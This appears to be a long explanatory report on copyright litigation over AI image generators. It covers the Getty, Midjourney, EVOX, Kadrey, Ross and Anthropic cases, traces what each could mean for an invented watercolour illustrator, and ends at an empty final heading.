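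Getty also dropped its claim about the pictures that Stable Diffusion produces. It had offered only 13 examples of photographs that the model allegedly copied, and Stability disputed who owned them. Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the copies. The judge, Joanna Smith, noted that the block had given Getty most of what it could have won on that claim. A developer can apparently defeat a claim about particular outputs by blocking a few prompts, without paying for the pictures or retraining the model.

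Getty's remaining argument relied on a UK law that forbids people to import or distribute an "infringing copy", which lets owners stop shipments of pirated books or discs made abroad. An article counts as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that making Stable Diffusion's weights in the UK would have required copying Getty's photographs there, so the weights were an infringing copy when Stability offered them for download to British users.

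In November 2025 Smith agreed that an "article" could be something intangible, such as an AI model, but she dismissed the claim because the model was not a copy of Getty's photographs. She wrote that "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Stability had adjusted the model's weights by training it on the photographs, but that did not make the model an infringing copy.

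The two judges heard different arguments, so this ruling does not necessarily contradict Orrick's in *Andersen*. Getty accepted that Stable Diffusion stores no copies of its pictures (High Court of Justice, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*, 2025). The American artists say that it does, citing research into memorisation. Smith therefore never had to decide whether a model that can reproduce a photograph contains a copy of it. That same month, the German music-rights society GEMA persuaded a Munich court that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics.

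The claim that a model is itself a copy may help few artists. Researchers have extracted only a small number of pictures from Stable Diffusion, most of which appeared many times in its training data. An artist whose work the model memorised could argue that every download of the weights infringes her copyright, but one whose 400 paintings each appeared once would probably have no evidence that the model memorised any of them.

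Getty won on one point, which concerned trade marks. Early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes put a distorted Getty or iStock watermark on their pictures, presumably because so many of the training photographs had one. Smith found that this infringed Getty's trade marks in a very small number of cases, from two of the earliest versions. According to Mondaq, she held Stability responsible rather than the person who typed the prompt, because Stability controlled the training data. She called her findings "both historic and extremely limited in scope". Few illustrators could bring such a claim, because they would need to own a trade mark that the generator reproduces.

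The win cost Getty far more than it is likely to bring in. Getty must pay 69.4% of Stability's legal costs, starting with an interim payment of almost £4.4 million (Popple and Acton, 2026). The loser of an English lawsuit normally pays most of the other side's costs, and a freelance illustrator could not take that risk. A group action was not available either, because the court had refused before the trial to allow a representative claim on behalf of about 50,000 photographers and other creators. It was not satisfied that anyone could define the group properly or avoid examining each member's case separately.

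In her December 2025 ruling in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (High Court of Justice, 2025), Smith let Getty appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". She said reasonable lawyers could disagree about the question and no court had previously considered it for an AI model. She also had the court's order record that Getty had abandoned the training claim, so that nobody could later say she had decided it. The case reached the Court of Appeal in 2026, as Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in the week of the hearing. Popple and Acton expected a judgment within one or two months of the hearing.

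Even if Getty wins the appeal, Stability may easily get around the ruling. Popple and Acton point out that only people who download the model bring the weights into the UK. Those who use it through a website send their prompts to servers abroad, which would presumably not infringe. The appeal also cannot address the training itself. The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes that AI companies can avoid UK copyright law by training their models abroad.

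Smith suggested that Getty might have a case in the country where Stability trained the model, and Getty is already suing in the United States. It first sued in Delaware in February 2023, but after two and a half years the court had not ruled on the main claims, because Stability argued that it was the wrong court. In August 2025 Getty withdrew the case and refiled it in northern California, where it is making the training claim that it could not pursue in London.

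### Why famous characters make an easier case

Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued Midjourney in 2025 over images of their characters, including Darth Vader, Bart Simpson and Bugs Bunny. They object both to the training and to the images Midjourney generates for users. They are in a much better position than most artists to challenge the generated images.

American copyright can protect a character as well as the films or drawings in which it appears. The federal appeals court for California set out the conditions in 2015 in *DC Comics v. Towle*, a case about replicas of Batman's car. The character must have both physical and conceptual qualities, be recognisable wherever it appears, and have especially distinctive traits. Yoda easily meets these conditions. A picture of Yoda on a surfboard may therefore infringe Disney's copyright even if no film contains such a scene.

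The film studios can put a generated picture next to the character, and a jury does not need to understand how the model works. Sarah Andersen, by contrast, would have to find parts of a specific drawing in an imitation of her comics. The studios also have clear records of ownership, which Getty lacked for some of its 13 photographs.

Fame also makes a generator more likely to reproduce a character. Characters such as Bart Simpson probably appear in a huge number of training pictures under the same name, so the generator learns them well. An illustrator who has drawn the same badger through five picture books may own a protected character too, but a generator trained on only a few pictures of it may never reproduce it. The rule therefore gives the strongest protection to characters that are already worth the most.

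Midjourney's main defence is fair use. It also argues that the studios have "unclean hands" because they use AI themselves. If the studios train generators on other people's pictures, Midjourney argues, this is "powerful evidence" that the industry regards the practice as fair (Grant, 2026, *Midjourney strikes back*). In June 2026 a magistrate judge, who handles preliminary matters in the case, ordered the studios to hand over some information about their use of AI but refused Midjourney's broader requests (Law360, *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*). Midjourney has asked for a review.

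The argument may be weak as a defence, but studios and the artists they hire do have different interests. A studio that wins its case against Midjourney would still be free to train a generator on its own archive, which includes decades of drawings by staff artists who do not own the copyright. It could then hire fewer people to make new drawings.

### Midjourney's training data

The studios have obtained unusually thorough access to Midjourney's training data. On 29 September 2026 the magistrate judge approved an agreement under which Midjourney must hand over all the pictures and videos it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. According to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026), Midjourney has to find every place where it stores the data and transfer a complete copy, including the captions and an index, to cloud storage that the studios'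 lawyers and experts control. A named person must then swear, under penalty of perjury, that Midjourney has left nothing out, and the studios may question that person under oath.

This should make it hard for Midjourney to dispute that it copied a particular film still or publicity picture. The studios' experts will also be able to count how often each character appears and compare the captions with the prompts that produce infringing pictures.

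The artists have had less success. In June 2025 a magistrate judge in *Andersen* refused to order Midjourney to hand over training data from outside the LAION datasets, because the artists' copyright claims against Midjourney did not cover it at the time. In January 2026 the artists asked to add new evidence of copying by Midjourney and DeviantArt. Only the studios' lawyers and experts will have access to the data that Midjourney gives the studios, so an illustrator will not be able to use it to find out whether her own work is included.

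### Who is responsible for what users make

Midjourney is also trying to use a recent Supreme Court ruling to remove part of the studios' case. The dispute depends on the difference between direct and secondary liability. A company is directly liable for copies it makes itself, and it may be secondarily liable for copies its customers make if it contributed to the infringement or encouraged it.

In March 2026 the Supreme Court decided *Cox v. Sony*, in which record companies had sued an internet provider over customers who shared music illegally. The Court limited the provider's liability for its customers' infringement, in an opinion that Law360's *The Biggest Copyright Rulings Of 2026* (2026) calls major. AI developers now cite the case to argue that a company is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended that infringement. In July Midjourney asked the court hearing the film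 studios' lawsuit to reject their claim that it contributes to infringement by its users.

The studios replied in August that Midjourney misreads the decision. According to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*, they argue that the decision still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement. The motion was still pending in mid-October.

The comparison between Midjourney and an internet provider is not very convincing. An internet provider carries whatever files its customers send, whereas Midjourney selected the training pictures, built the model and produces each image on its own computers. The studios can therefore argue that Midjourney makes the copies itself, which would be direct infringement that the Supreme Court's ruling would not protect. Smith used similar reasoning in London when she held Stability responsible for the watermarks,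 although she was applying trade mark law.

The ruling may do more damage to claims against developers that publish their weights. When someone downloads Stable Diffusion and runs it at home, Stability does not produce the picture and may not know that it exists. The artists in *Andersen* therefore rely more on showing that Stability induced its users to infringe. Orrick found that claim plausible in 2024, before the Supreme Court's decision, and the artists will now probably need stronger evidence of Stability's intent.

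### A suit over car photographs

EVOX Productions, which licenses photographs of cars, sued Stability, Runway, DeviantArt and the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. It says the LAION datasets included about 104,000 of its pictures. EVOX is closer to a working photographer's position than Disney is, because its pictures have commercial value but no famous characters.

Three of the defendants asked the court in October to dismiss the case, and the hearing is due on 11 January 2027. PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) sets out their arguments. Stability says that training a general-purpose model on the photographs was fair use, and that the generated pictures share only a "look" with EVOX's: white backgrounds, lighting and camera height. This raises the problem of style again, which may be worse for product photographs because they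 leave less room for personal expression than paintings do.

The defendants also say that EVOX sued too late. Copyright owners in the United States have three years to bring a claim, and Stability argues that Stable Diffusion and the LAION datasets were public by October 2022. Courts often count the three years from when the owner discovered the infringement or should have, so EVOX could argue that it sued in time. If Stability wins on this point, many artists who have waited for the outcome of other cases may have lost their claims over the first versions of Stable Diffusion.

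Artists in the proposed class in *Andersen* probably have more time to sue, because a pending class action normally pauses the filing deadline for its members. A newer model may also involve new copying, and so a new deadline. Neither applies to artists outside the class whose complaint is about the original training.

### What each plaintiff could win

These plaintiffs would gain very different things by winning, and most of those gains would be of little direct use to Brandt, who owns 400 paintings but no famous character.

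| Plaintiff | What a win could bring | Direct effect on Brandt |
|---|---|---|
| Artists in *Andersen* | Damages for the class, and limits on the models | A share of the money if she qualifies |
| Getty in the UK | Damages, and an end to British downloads of the affected models | None |
| Film studios | Damages, and a block on their characters | None |
| EVOX | Damages for its own photographs | None |

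Brandt could receive money only from the artists' case, and she might not qualify. American artists generally have to register a work with the U.S. Copyright Office before they can sue over it, and many freelancers never do. She would receive nothing for the 60 pictures she made for a greeting-card company, because the company owns them. The defendants could also settle for a large sum that leaves each person little once it is divided among millions.

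Any damages Getty won would go first to Getty, and what a photographer received would depend on the contract. Getty owns some of its pictures outright, including many taken by staff and by freelancers hired for the day. It licenses others from the photographers who took them.

A court order that stopped an image generator from producing pictures of Darth Vader would help Disney sell licences for the character. It might also create a little work for artists, if a company that wanted an official picture had to commission one. But it would make no difference to a publisher who wants a watercolour of a hedgehog, because no studio holds the rights to hedgehogs in general.

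The plaintiffs could do more for other artists by winning a ruling that unlicensed training is not fair use. *Andersen*, the studios' case, Getty's American suit and EVOX's could each lead to one. Brandt could then rely on the same reasoning in her own claim, and developers would have a reason to offer licences before anyone sued. The studios have the money to pursue the question through every appeal, so they may establish a rule that benefits artists they do not represent. They could equally settle once Midjourney blocks their characters and pays them, which would leave the question of training undecided.

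The scope of the ruling would matter as much as the result. A judge might hold Midjourney liable because its pictures of famous characters compete with licensed merchandise. That reasoning would not easily apply to Brandt's paintings. She would gain more from a ruling that copying whole pictures to train a commercial generator is unlawful even when the outputs copy nothing.

Developers could respond to such a ruling by moving their training abroad, as the result in London suggests. American copyright law, like British law, generally applies only to copying within the country. Plaintiffs would then have to show that the finished model contains copies or makes them for American users, and Brandt has little evidence of either. Other developers would train on licensed pictures, and the client could still use their generators instead of hiring an artist for the hedgehog commission.

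## Whether competition from AI output counts as copyright harm

A publisher might generate a picture of a hedgehog instead of hiring Hanna Brandt, the invented watercolour illustrator. In a copyright case, her lost commission can count only under the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market for the original. Judges disagree about whether competition from works that copy nothing counts as such an effect, and so far they have worked out the rules in cases about text.

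### Three kinds of market harm

In June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria of the Northern District of California distinguished three kinds of market harm in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, had sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate websites and training its Llama language models on them.

| Kind of harm | What happens | What the owner needs to show |
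|---|---|---|
| Copies in the output | Users get the work, or something very close to it, from the model | The model reproduces enough of the work to replace it for some buyers |
| Lost licence fees | The developer trains without buying a licence | A market for such licences exists or is likely to develop, and the law entitles the owner to its fees |
| Market dilution | The model makes many works that compete with the original without copying it | Buyers choose those works instead, and training on copyrighted works made the model better at producing them |

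The authors argued mainly that Llama could reproduce their books and that they had lost licence fees, and the court rejected both arguments. No expert on either side found that Llama could reproduce more than 50 words from any of the books, even with prompts designed to extract text. In an earlier case over Google Books, a court found no significant harm even though users could see scattered snippets adding up to as much as 16% of a book. An artist whose painting a generator has memorised would have better evidence, because a near-copy of the whole picture can replace the original, but generators have memorised few pictures.

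The claim about licence fees had some factual basis. Meta's head of generative AI had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences, and the company gave up on licensing partly because individual authors, rather than their publishers, generally held the necessary rights. Chhabria considered this irrelevant because he thought the law did not entitle the authors to such fees.

### Why Chhabria would count dilution

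Chhabria reasoned that copyright exists to give people a reason to create. When a reader buys an AI-written romance instead of a human-written one, the human author has less reason to write another, even if the two books share no sentences. Earlier courts seldom had to consider such harm, because one similar book does little damage to another. But a language model can produce "literally millions of secondary works", and Chhabria thought that copyright owners would often win because of dilution at this scale.

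The theory came largely from the judge. According to Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025), he repeatedly asked at the hearing whether AI content could flood the market. Authors Alliance, which represents writers who favour broad fair use, has since become one of the theory's main critics.

Chhabria expected the damage to vary, with AI novels probably not hurting sales of Agatha Christie's books but possibly keeping the next Agatha Christie from finding readers. He also said that a model that produces good pictures on demand could "greatly affect the market" for them. Artists' lawyers can quote that remark, but he had no evidence about images before him, and the remark does not bind other judges.

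Two days earlier, Judge William Alsup of the same court had taken the opposite view in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, another suit by authors. He held that training on books was fair use. He treated Anthropic's library of pirated books separately, and that part of the case led to a large settlement. Alsup compared the training to teaching schoolchildren to write well, which can also produce an "explosion of competing works". He concluded that copyright law is not concerned with that kind of displacement. Chhabria called the analogy "inapt" because a single person can use a model to produce countless works with a tiny fraction of the usual time and creativity.

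Alsup was right that authors have never been able to stop rivals who learned from their books. But copyright exists to encourage authors, and schoolchildren who learn to write may become authors, whereas a generator may leave fewer people able to make a living by writing.

The U.S. Copyright Office had already sided with the broader view in May 2025, in its pre-publication study of AI training. It reasoned that the Copyright Act refers to any effect on the potential market, which includes competition from works that copy nothing. It warned that the speed and scale of AI output could dilute the market for works of the same kind. It also thought that imitations of an artist's style could harm the artist's market even if none infringed, which would make style relevant at least as evidence of harm. The Office acknowledged that this was uncharted territory.

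### Why Meta won anyway

Meta's expert found that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on sales of the authors' books, at least in the short term. The authors had not mentioned dilution in their complaint. In reply to Meta, they offered little more than a short passage about AI-written books flooding Amazon, which came from an expert's report.

Chhabria listed what the authors had left unanswered:

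1. Could Llama itself write such books, or would it soon be able to?
2. Did the AI-written books compete with these authors' own, such as Silverman's memoir?
3. How many sales did they take, and would the losses grow?
4. How much greater was the threat than it would have been if developers could not copy the authors' books?

He also held that training a language model was highly transformative, so the authors had to win decisively on market harm, and they could not do that with speculation. He ruled for Meta on the training claim, while accepting that the result might be "in significant tension with reality". The ruling applies only to the thirteen authors.

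### A direct competitor: Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The first AI training case to reach argument on fair use in a federal appeals court involved a much simpler kind of competition. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a service that lawyers pay to search court decisions. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in each decision. Ross Intelligence, a startup, wanted to build a rival search engine. A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for Ross, each with a legal question and several passages from court decisions. To frame the questions, the contractor copied thousands of headnotes.

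The appeal focused mainly on market harm from the start. Ross's lawyer had barely begun speaking in June 2026 when a judge asked him to turn to the fourth factor, according to the Third Circuit (2026) transcript. The law firm Sterne Kessler reports that he conceded that Ross's product and Westlaw were "at some level" the same to a user. Ross had run advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, and some law firms had switched.

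On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, ruled for Thomson Reuters in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court held that Thomson Reuters's headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them was not fair, because Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used them for a highly similar purpose.

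Montgomery-Reeves also noted that Ross's system was "not a generative AI". It found existing passages in court decisions and wrote nothing new, so the case involved one rival product and no flood of new works. Before the hearing, Jahner (2026) had pointed out in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that headnotes involve relatively little creativity, unlike the material in the larger AI lawsuits.

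The ruling offers some support for claims about lost training fees. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, found in 2025 that Ross harmed both Westlaw's research business and its right to sell its data for training. Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) explains that Ross lost the second point because it didn't produce enough evidence that no market for training data could exist. The appeals court upheld his decision. Justia's *U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit* (2026) lists four reasons: the commercial purpose of the copying, its extent, how little Ross transformed the material, and harm to the "value and potential markets" of Thomson Reuters's work.

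Some press coverage turned this into a general rule. Mills (2026) reported in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* that AI training is not fair use whenever a market for licensing the data exists or is emerging. The court's stated holding contains no such rule and relies on direct competition for a similar purpose. Lost licence fees were at most one of several considerations, and the others also favoured Thomson Reuters.

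Lawyers disagree about how far the Third Circuit's reasoning extends. Within ten days of the ruling, the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, published *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026). Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect parties in other AI cases to test the ruling almost immediately. The ruling does not bind the California judges hearing the artists' class action, Getty's American suit and the film studios' case.

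Of the plaintiffs in the image cases, Getty's position looks most like Thomson Reuters's, because an image generator can supply pictures to Getty's own customers. Chhabria suggested in a footnote that training is less transformative if the developer designed the model to produce works that compete with the originals, so a generator advertised as a replacement for stock photography would be easier to challenge in court than a general chatbot. Stability could answer that its model creates new pictures, whereas Ross's system never generated new text. Brandt's position is less like Thomson Reuters's, since a developer is unlikely to have built its product to take one watercolour painter's customers.

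### The problem of circular licence fees

Lost fees are hard to count as harm, because an owner can demand a fee for training only if training without permission is unlawful. If a court treats the missing fee as proof that the training was unlawful, it assumes the answer to the question it has to decide. The same argument would work in every fair use case. For example, a novelist could claim a lost fee when a newspaper quotes a line from her novel in a review without paying.

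Chhabria followed earlier appeals court decisions that deal with this problem by ignoring fees for transformative uses. Judge Eumi Lee faced the same problem in March 2025 in *Concord v. Anthropic*, where music publishers wanted an early order to stop Anthropic from training on their song lyrics. The publishers said they were losing licence fees. Lee refused the order, partly because they were asking her to assume a market for licences while the question of fair use was still open.

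Copyright owners reply that some licensing markets exist regardless of how a court later rules. In a 1994 case about Texaco scientists who photocopied journal articles, the federal appeals court in New York counted lost fees only from markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". A payment system for such photocopying already existed. The Copyright Office takes a similar approach to AI. It says unlicensed training should count against a developer where licences are available, but may not where licensing is impracticable.

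This reply is stronger for pictures than it was for Silverman's books, because stock libraries already sell licences for training. The circularity remains, though, because companies may be buying those licences partly to avoid lawsuits, in which case a firm ruling for developers would shrink the market. The licences may also provide things that a web download does not, such as clean captions and signed releases from the people pictured, and developers might still pay for those.

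*Kadrey* and *Ross* conflict less than their results suggest. Chhabria excluded lost licence fees because he found Meta's use highly transformative, while the Third Circuit considered Ross's use barely transformative. An image artist's claim for lost fees may therefore depend on how a judge describes the generator's purpose. Even if the claim succeeds, it concerns the price of a training licence. Losing the six covers a year that Brandt used to paint for a publisher is a separate and probably much larger loss.

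### The objection that copyright allows rivals

Critics of the market dilution theory say copyright protects a work against copies and near-copies, but has never protected its owner from other people's new work. A thriller writer cannot sue over a hundred other thrillers that came out in the same month. According to Mass Law Blog, Chhabria's approach has "no counterpart in the copyright statute or prior case law".

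The argument has since moved to a New York case in which news publishers and authors are suing OpenAI and Microsoft. By November 2026 outside groups had filed 56 briefs in the case, with 29 supporting the plaintiffs, 19 the companies, and 8 neither side. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, reports that at least 44 of the briefs discussed dilution. Kang writes for Authors Alliance, which filed one of the briefs.

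Authors Alliance called dilution "ordinary competition". The Electronic Frontier Foundation similarly argued that Julia Quinn, who wrote the historical romance series *Bridgerton*, has no right to keep other romances off the market, even those people write with AI. Authors Alliance also fears that judges would apply the rule outside AI, because "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". Many authors and artists learn by studying existing work, so a broad rule could eventually harm them.

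The Association of American Publishers told the court that its members could lose sales and visibility to AI books "built on the backs of their own works". Entertainment unions quoted an early OpenAI employee who predicted that genre fiction writers would worry more about being replaced on Amazon as the company's models improved. The remark makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that nobody could have foreseen the competition, though it does not prove lost sales.

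Chhabria had already answered part of the objection. A thriller writer's rivals do not usually copy her whole book onto their computers to compete with her, but the developer does. It therefore needs a defence, which requires a court to consider how the copying affects her market. He also distinguished older cases in which companies copied video game console code to make compatible games. Their products competed with the console makers' own but did not benefit from the creative parts of the code, whereas generators benefit from the creative choices in the works they learn from.

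The fear of a wider rule also seems manageable, since the fourth factor concerns only substantial harm. A painter who photocopies a few hundred watercolours to study them will not flood any market. Still, the objection is persuasive if a generator trained without the copyrighted works would have competed just as well, because only then has the owner lost sales to the technology rather than to the copying. Chhabria's fourth unanswered question concerned this situation, and it may be the hardest for artists.

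### What an image artist would have to prove

If Brandt sued the developer that trained a generator on the 400 paintings she owns, she could easily show that the generator can make competing pictures, since anyone can type in a prompt and look at the result. The *Kadrey* plaintiffs could not assume that Llama could write competing books, because a developer might have configured it so that it could not write whole books.

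Next she would have to identify the market. The fourth factor concerns the market for the copyrighted work, meaning her existing paintings. If a card company used to license her fox in a red rowing boat and now generates a fox instead, the lost fee is a harm to that market. The hedgehog cover is different because she had no copyright in a picture that did not exist yet. She could argue that copyright is meant to encourage future work, as Chhabria emphasised, but a judge might still exclude commissions. The dilution argument may therefore help photographers and illustrators who license existing pictures more than concept artists and others who are paid by the job.

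She would also need figures for her losses. The stock marketplace study described earlier found that sales of human-made pictures fell by 28% after AI images arrived, which is far better evidence than press reports about Amazon. But the study covered a whole marketplace and all AI images, so the developer would say that her buyers are different, or that they used a competitor's generator. An economist could compare the change in her licence income after the generator's release with the change for artists whose subjects it draws badly, but one freelancer's numbers would probably be too small to prove anything.

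Finally, Brandt would have to separate the effect of the copying from the effect of AI in general. Chhabria compared the actual market with one in which developers had not trained on copyrighted books, not with one without language models. In an invented example, Brandt's sales fall from 100 licences a year to 72. If she would have sold 95 had generators been trained only on public-domain pictures, unlicensed copying accounts for 23 of the 28 lost sales. If she would have sold 74, it accounts for 2.

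Courts also ask what would happen if the same kind of copying became widespread. That gives Brandt a good answer if the developer objects that her 400 paintings made no difference among two billion. The useful comparison is with a world where no developer trains on pictures without permission, rather than one where a single developer leaves out her work. The marketplace study cannot provide that comparison.

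In *Kadrey*, plenty of evidence showed that training on books improved a model's creativity and its ability to write at length. An artist would need similar tests for pictures, in which buyers choose between the output of two generators that differ only in whether they were trained with unlicensed work. Such tests are expensive, and their results may change. If developers learn to make equally appealing pictures from licensed or public-domain images, as Adobe says it can with Firefly, the harm caused by unlicensed copying will shrink even while artists' total losses grow.

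Unlike claims about famous characters or recognisable styles, dilution claims may favour lesser-known artists. Under Chhabria's reasoning, an artist who sells animal pictures to people who have never heard of her may have suffered much more harm than one whose buyers want her work in particular. Lesser-known artists are also the least able to pay for an economist to prove the harm, though a class action would spread the cost if a court allowed one.

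### What a finding against fair use would change

Even if artists won completely on dilution, the ruling would not stop AI images from competing with their work. Chhabria stressed that a developer that loses on fair use can usually continue if it pays for permission, and he called the idea that such rulings would halt the technology "ridiculous". A developer could also switch to pictures that are out of copyright.

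Chhabria counted the flood of competing works as harm by comparing the real market with one in which the models did not learn from copyrighted books. This is in tension with his prediction that developers would buy licences if they had to, because a licensed model could produce the same flood. The practical difference for the author would then be the fee, and he had refused to count the loss of that fee as harm in its own right. One can defend his reasoning by treating the fee as compensation for lost sales, as he did, but it would compensate artists properly only if it matched those losses.

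Licence fees might not protect artists from competition when a dataset contains billions of pictures. Suppose a developer paid one dollar for each of two billion training pictures and used the model to make 20 billion images. The licences would cost $2 billion but add only ten cents to the cost of each image. Brandt would receive $400. Her publisher would still save almost the whole price of a commission and would have little reason to hire her.

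## The Anthropic book settlement and what a copyright win pays

In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the suit in which Judge Alsup had held that training on books was fair use. The settlement is the largest payout copyright owners have won from an AI company so far, and it gives some idea of what illustrators and photographers could expect if one of their own cases succeeded.

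### How much each author receives

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case from Alsup, approved the deal on 20 July 2026 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). It covers a fixed list of 482,460 books, which works out at about $3,100 a book before costs. By April, owners had claimed 440,490 of the books, or 91.3%. Money for unclaimed books goes to the owners who did claim, which roughly cancels out the costs, as a calculation in Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) shows:

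| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement fund, before interest | $1,500,000,000 |
| Lawyers' fees | $101,561,111 |
| Expenses so far, and a reserve for future ones | $20,855,197 |
| Awards to the three lead plaintiffs | $45,000 |
| Left for copyright owners | $1,377,538,692 |
| Per claimed book | about $3,127 |

The lawyers had first asked for $300 million. If the judge had agreed, each book would have earned about $450 less.

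Many authors have to share the $3,127 with their publisher. If the publisher still holds the rights, the standard split is half each, or about $1,564, according to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*. Authors who published their own books or got their rights back keep the full amount, and textbook authors receive whatever share their contracts provide. Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list, so its half could come to about $21 million.

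Some illustrators will receive money too. Co-authors divide the author's half, so the writer and illustrator of a picture book might get about $780 each. An artist who painted only the cover will probably get nothing, because she usually doesn't own the right to reproduce the book.

The first payments, of $2,203.56 a book, were due in the week of 23 November 2026. Anthropic must pay the rest of the settlement within 30 days of its stock market listing, which took place that month. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Bartz Class Counsels says payouts on or before Nov. 15* (2026) estimates the second payment at about $930 a book.

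### What Anthropic paid for

Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. It kept them in its own library and used only some of them for training. Alsup held that, on the evidence so far presented, keeping the pirated library was not fair use. Anthropic settled in August 2025, four months before a jury was due to hear the piracy claim.

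The money is therefore compensation for pirated copies. Anthropic told the court that it had not trained any of its commercially released language models on any part of the two pirate collections. But the owners also gave up any copyright claim over Anthropic's training on the listed books before 25 August 2025. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v Anthropic Settlement Gets Preliminary Approval* (2025) points out that this release is broader than the piracy claim heading for trial.

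The owners can still sue over anything Anthropic did from that date on, and over text that Claude produces at any time. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files but can keep its models. Some authors asked for more, including a licensing scheme, credit for sources in Claude's answers, deletion of the models and a ban on training with scanned books. Martínez-Olguín replied that these requests went beyond what the settlement could provide. Veltman (2026) reports in *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* that some authors consider the payout small compensation for a continuing threat from generative AI.

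The settlement doesn't require Anthropic to license books for future training. Alsup had held that the company could buy printed books and scan them for its library. Under his reasoning, a developer can avoid a similar payout by buying one copy of each book, which costs far less than $3,000.

The piracy argument may be weaker for pictures, because developers of image generators took most of their training data from web pages anyone could visit. An artist who posts a painting online lets people look at it without selling them a copy, so her case falls somewhere between a pirated book and a purchased one. A court could decide either way, and a settlement sets no precedent that would help her.

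### Why most of the pirated books did not qualify

Anthropic downloaded about seven million copies of books, so the list covers only about 7% of them. Some were duplicates. The others had to meet three conditions:

1. The book had an ISBN or an ASIN, the numbers that booksellers and Amazon use to identify a title.
2. The owner registered it with the U.S. Copyright Office within five years of publication.
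3. The owner also registered it before Anthropic downloaded it, or within three months of publication.

The third condition comes from the rules on statutory damages, which a court can award for each work without proof of financial loss. Copyright owners can claim them only if they registered the work in time. Judge Alsup's *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) gives the range as $200 to $150,000 a work and the most common award as $750. If the class had won at trial, Anthropic could have owed from about $96 million to $72 billion.

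The threat of statutory damages gave Anthropic a strong reason to settle, so the $3,000 reflects the risk of a trial more than the value of a book to a language model. Owners who registered too late could still sue, but they would have to prove their losses or Anthropic's gains from their particular books. They could not recover their lawyers' fees either, so a lawsuit could easily cost more than it brought in.

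The second condition lets a court presume that the details in the registration are correct, including who owns the book. Without it, the judge might have had to examine ownership separately for hundreds of thousands of books, which could have ended the class action.

Foreign books and books without an American registration made up the vast majority of what Anthropic took, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement*. Some authors missed out on payment because their publishers had not registered their books. One told the site that her first publisher had failed to register three of her books but would take half the money for the two it did register. The publisher Macmillan has offered to compensate authors for its own failures to register. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) notes that people outside the class can still sue.

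### How many artists would meet the same conditions

Few photographers would qualify for a similar settlement. Professional Photographers of America (2024), a trade association with 35,000 members, told Congress that fewer than 3% of professional photographers register their work. The figure comes from surveys of its members, and the association was arguing for simpler rules. Many members photograph weddings or schools, so registration may be more common among photographers who sell to magazines or stock libraries.

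Registration is still a heavy burden. The association's members often take more than 50,000 pictures a year and earn $38,000 on average. One application cost $55, could cover up to 750 photographs and took up to two hours to prepare. Registering 50,000 pictures would therefore require 67 applications, which would cost $3,685 and take up to 134 hours. A photographer could save most of that money and time by registering only the pictures she publishes. The Copyright Office has since proposed raising the fee to $85. Fstoppers' *What the Upcoming Copyright Office Fee Increase Means for Photographers* (2026) reported that the increase would take effect in mid-November 2026 unless Congress intervened.

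Illustrators register more often, but many never do. *Possible Rule Change* (2024), a note by the law firm Marks Gray, cites surveys by artists' groups in which 50% to 60% of artists had registered none of their work. The others may have registered only a few pieces. Artists' groups told the Copyright Office that registration costs too much compared with what a picture is likely to earn.

The U.S. Copyright Office responded with *Group Registration of Two-Dimensional Artwork* (2025), a rule that took effect in February 2026. An artist can now register up to 20 pictures in one application if she published them all in the same calendar year. Hanna Brandt, the invented watercolour illustrator, would pay $18,000 to register her 400 paintings one at a time, at the $45 fee listed in APA's *USCO* (2026), a notice from an association of photographers. In full groups of 20, at $85 per group, she would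 pay $1,700.

If Brandt registered her paintings now, she could claim statutory damages only for copying that starts after registration, not for copying that developers have already done. A class defined like the one in *Bartz* would also exclude any painting she published more than five years before registering it.

Pictures on the web also have no equivalent of an ISBN. In *Bartz*, lawyers could use the ISBN attached to a pirated file to find the book's registration. A picture in a training dataset may have only a web address and a rough caption, while its registration may list it under a title such as "Fox 3". Software could compare the pictures themselves, but that would require copies of all the registered ones.

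### What the same payout would mean for two billion pictures

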